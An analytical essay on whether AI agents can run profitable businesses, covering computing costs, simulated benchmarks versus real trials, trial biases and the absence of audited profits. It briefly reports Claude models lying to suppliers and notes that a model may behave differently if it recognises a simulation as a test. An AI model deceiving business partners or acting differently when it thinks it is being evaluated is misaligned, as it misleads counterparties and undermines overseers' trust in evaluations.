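Saul's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read 320.7 million tokens in the 24 hours. *GPT-5.6’s Benchmarks Are Great*, a blog post about the release, gives the model's price as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At that price, the reading alone would have cost about $1,600, more than four times the missing amount.

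A discount could explain the difference. Developers commonly charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, and an agent in a loop sends mostly the same history at every turn. If Saul's repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price and made up 87% of what it read, the reading would have cost about $348. The share would have to be a little higher because the bill also covered the text Saul wrote, but that is still realistic.

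August's bill is harder to explain this way. It works out at about $10 per million tokens, compared with $1.08 in July, and is well above what the same tokens would have cost at Sol's full price. Some of the other six models may be more expensive, or Bottleneck Labs may have counted tokens differently in the two trials. Either way, the model provider's bill is a much more reliable record of spending than a token count.

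### What Make Me a Million-Bench leaves out

The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, so they earned back about 23 cents for each dollar they spent. Faisal notes that these losses exclude computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish.

Bottleneck Labs' August trial allows a rough estimate of the computing cost. Its agents cost about $5.56 an hour to run, including time spent paused. At that rate, 15 businesses running for 77 hours each would have used about $6,400 of computing. The total loss would have been around $9,200, and the businesses would have earned back 8 cents per dollar spent. The August trial used different models and scaffolds, so the true computing cost could easily be half or twice as much. But even at a fifth of the August rate, computing would have increased the published loss by nearly half.

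Rescheck Desk, the most promising of the 15, spent $450 and took in $316, a loss of $134. Computing charged at the August rate would have added $428 to its costs and raised the loss to $562.

Including computing costs could change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each ran five businesses, and Astra lost $566 less in total, or $1.47 less for every hour a business ran. If Astra's computing cost over $1.47 an hour more than Fable's, Fable would have come first.

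Andon Labs could fill this gap without new runs, because it already charts the cost of each Vending-Bench 2 run separately from the score. It calculates that cost without any discount for repeated text, so an owner might pay less. Subtracting the $500 of starting money and the $810 of computing from GPT-6 Astra's balance of $15,515 leaves about $14,200, which is a small correction. Computing costs matter much more in the real businesses, which barely sold anything.

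### Revenue is easier to buy than profit

Some of the most ambitious claims about agents are only about revenue. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI the authority to double its revenue. An agent can do that by selling below cost or advertising without limit. Fable spent about $156 to win each $63 sale, so if the same prices held, doubling its budget would have doubled both its revenue and its loss. Skyfall's plan would be a better test if the target were profit after computing costs.

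Moneylab, a business that a Claude agent runs with $80 from its human partner, keeps a public ledger and announced on the website Product Hunt that it had its first revenue within 48 hours. A first sale doesn't show whether a business made a profit, and the first buyers are often friends of the owner.

The Stockholm café shows that a favourable news report can differ greatly from a business's financial results. In mid-May 2026, a month after the café opened, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café did have customers and plenty of press coverage. But according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, it lost about $6,000 under Google's Gemini, before fixed costs, and Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model.

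### Whether simulated scores predict real results

Anthropic set up its office shop partly to see how results from the simulated vending machine would carry over to the physical world. A year and a half later, there is still little evidence on this.

Agents make money more easily in simulations. *LemonadeBench* (2026) puts models in charge of a lemonade stand for 30 simulated days, with ingredients that spoil, costs that vary and demand that changes. Every model made a profit, and the best earned 70% of what a perfect strategy would. None of the 23 online businesses in the Bottleneck Labs and Make Me a Million-Bench trials made a profit. The lemonade stand, like the simulated vending machine, comes with customers, while an online business has to find them.

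Even if every model scores higher in simulations than in real businesses, simulations could still show which model will do better in a real one. Checking this requires results from the same version of a model in both settings, and few versions have been tested in both.

| Model with real money | Real result | Vending-Bench 2 balance | Same version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No revenue in two trials | $9,619 | Yes |
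| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 sales, average loss $203 | $9,628 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No sales, average loss $89 | $15,515 | No, this is GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 sale, average loss $256 | $16,484 | No, this is Gemini 4 Carbon |

The two exact matches, Fable 5.2 and Sol, have simulated scores only $9 apart, but Fable made 11 sales and Sol made none. Differences between the trials could explain the entire gap in sales, since Fable had about three times as much money for each business and Sol could not advertise in July.

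The last three models in the table took part in the same trial, so they are easier to compare. The simulated scores of the most closely related models suggested that Gemini would come first, then Astra, then Fable. The actual order was Astra, Fable, Gemini by profit and Fable, Gemini, Astra by sales, so neither matched. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

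For now, a simulated score is more useful for ruling a model out than for forecasting its income. A model that can't keep a simulated machine stocked will probably struggle with a real one, but success in the simulation doesn't show that a model can find customers. A model may also trade differently than it would in a real shop if it identifies the simulation as a possible test.

Andon Labs has a compromise it calls "digital clones". ZenML describes these as copies of a real business's situation that continue as simulations, so that researchers can repeat them. This should work well for comparing what different models do next, for example when a supplier is late, but it will work less well for comparing profits, because the customers are simulated once the copy starts running.

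### Which way each trial was tilted

Most of the real trials had some feature that made the agent look better or worse than it would in ordinary business.

| Feature | Where it occurred | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | Bottleneck Labs, Make Me a Million-Bench | Worse, because spending comes before sales |
| Holiday demand | Make Me a Million-Bench | Better for gifts, though advertising may cost more |
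| Press attention | Andon Market, the Stockholm café | Better, mostly in the first weeks |
| Friendly customers | AI Village | Better, because some people paid for the novelty |
| Customers trying to break the agent | The Wall Street Journal's newsroom | Worse |
| Free help from staff | Andon Labs' office machines | Better |
| Faulty tools | Saul's bank cards | Worse |

A shop in the news may attract both people who buy a souvenir and people who want to trick the agent. Nobody has measured either group, so we can't assume their effects on profit cancel out.

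Accidents also matter more in a short trial. In July, the Chrome browser used up all the memory on Saul's computer, and the machine eventually restarted. Saul lost three hours, an eighth of the trial, and its log contains no sign that it had noticed the problem. The same accident would hardly matter in a business that ran for a year, unless it kept happening.

With only a few runs, luck can change the result a lot, though not consistently in one direction. Saul's single failure would be unsurprising even if such an agent succeeded half the time. At the 95% confidence level, seven failures out of seven in August are compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%, and 15 out of 15 with a rate of up to about 18%. Calculating these limits requires assuming that the attempts were independent and alike, but they weren't, because several businesses shared a model and all of them shared their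 trial's rules.

When people choose which results to announce, lucky successes get reported more often than failures. Suppose 50 owners each give an agent $100, and each has a 2% chance of making a profit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will make a profit and can post about it. The other owners may never mention their attempts.

### Who gains from the story

Andon Labs can benefit whether agents perform well or badly. Its founders began by testing Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, according to *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with them. A company that evaluates risks gains attention when agents misbehave. But Andon Labs also runs the Pion platform, and its conclusion that agents are close to running a profitable business is good publicity for the platform.

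There is little sign that it favours Anthropic. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2 although Claude had made 11 of the 12 sales, and it published some of the most damaging reports of Claude models lying to suppliers. Bias is harder to check for in the choice of what to test than in the results, because outsiders don't see the trials that a company decided not to run.

NanoCorp, which sells agent-run businesses, promises that an agent will run a very small company, handling the website, product, payments, email and sales follow-ups without human intervention. *NanoCorp* (2026), from the French business site Journal du Net, describes a test of the platform by the site's journalists. Such tests are useful because a platform can make money from its users even if none of their businesses do.

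Tally runs a business and writes the reports about it, and its $39 guide describes the system it runs on. Its sales could rise simply because people enjoy following the experiment. If Tally reaches $10,000, that will be evidence that people will pay to read about an agent running a business, but much weaker evidence that an agent can run a bakery supplier or a translation agency.

Critics have called these experiments advertising. One reader quoted by 褚 said of the July trial, "This is not an experiment, it's an advertisement." The complaint was that a single 24-hour run with no comparison could at most show that one agent had failed with one niche app while websites blocked it and its payment tools broke, not that the best models are unable to run a business. That is correct, and it also applies to a successful run.

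Publicizing a failure can also be good marketing. A story about an AI shopkeeper giving away a PlayStation is entertaining, makes the developer seem candid, and lets readers assume the model is good at more serious work. It also sets up a later announcement that the shop now makes money.

These reports can be good evidence even if they are also publicity, because outsiders can check much of what is in them. Bottleneck Labs published complete logs for all seven August agents, including their messages, actions and reasoning. Andon Labs lists the sales and loss of each of its 15 businesses, including the ones that sold nothing. A company that wanted only to impress customers would probably have withheld some of this.

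### The missing audit

No independently audited accounts have yet shown a profit from a business run by an agent. Anthropic's office shops come closest, since their money-losing weeks largely disappeared during phase two. But they didn't have to rent a shop on the street, and the customers at the main site worked for Anthropic, which made the model. To count as profitable under the full formula, the shops would also have to cover the cost of computing and the time of everyone who helped.

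Independent repetition is almost as rare. Epoch AI publishes Vending-Bench 2 scores, but it copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they aren't a second measurement. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs have come closer to checking each other, since they are separate companies that gave agents similar tasks, and neither saw a profit. Nobody has yet repeated either trial under the same rules. Repeating Make Me a Million-Bench would cost perhaps $10,000 if the computing estimate is about right.

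Anyone who claims a profit could support the claim with a few ordinary records. The bank statements should cover the whole period, and the payment company's records should extend far enough beyond it to include late refunds. The model provider's bill would show the computing cost. The owner would also need to record people's unpaid hours and disclose any earlier failed attempts.
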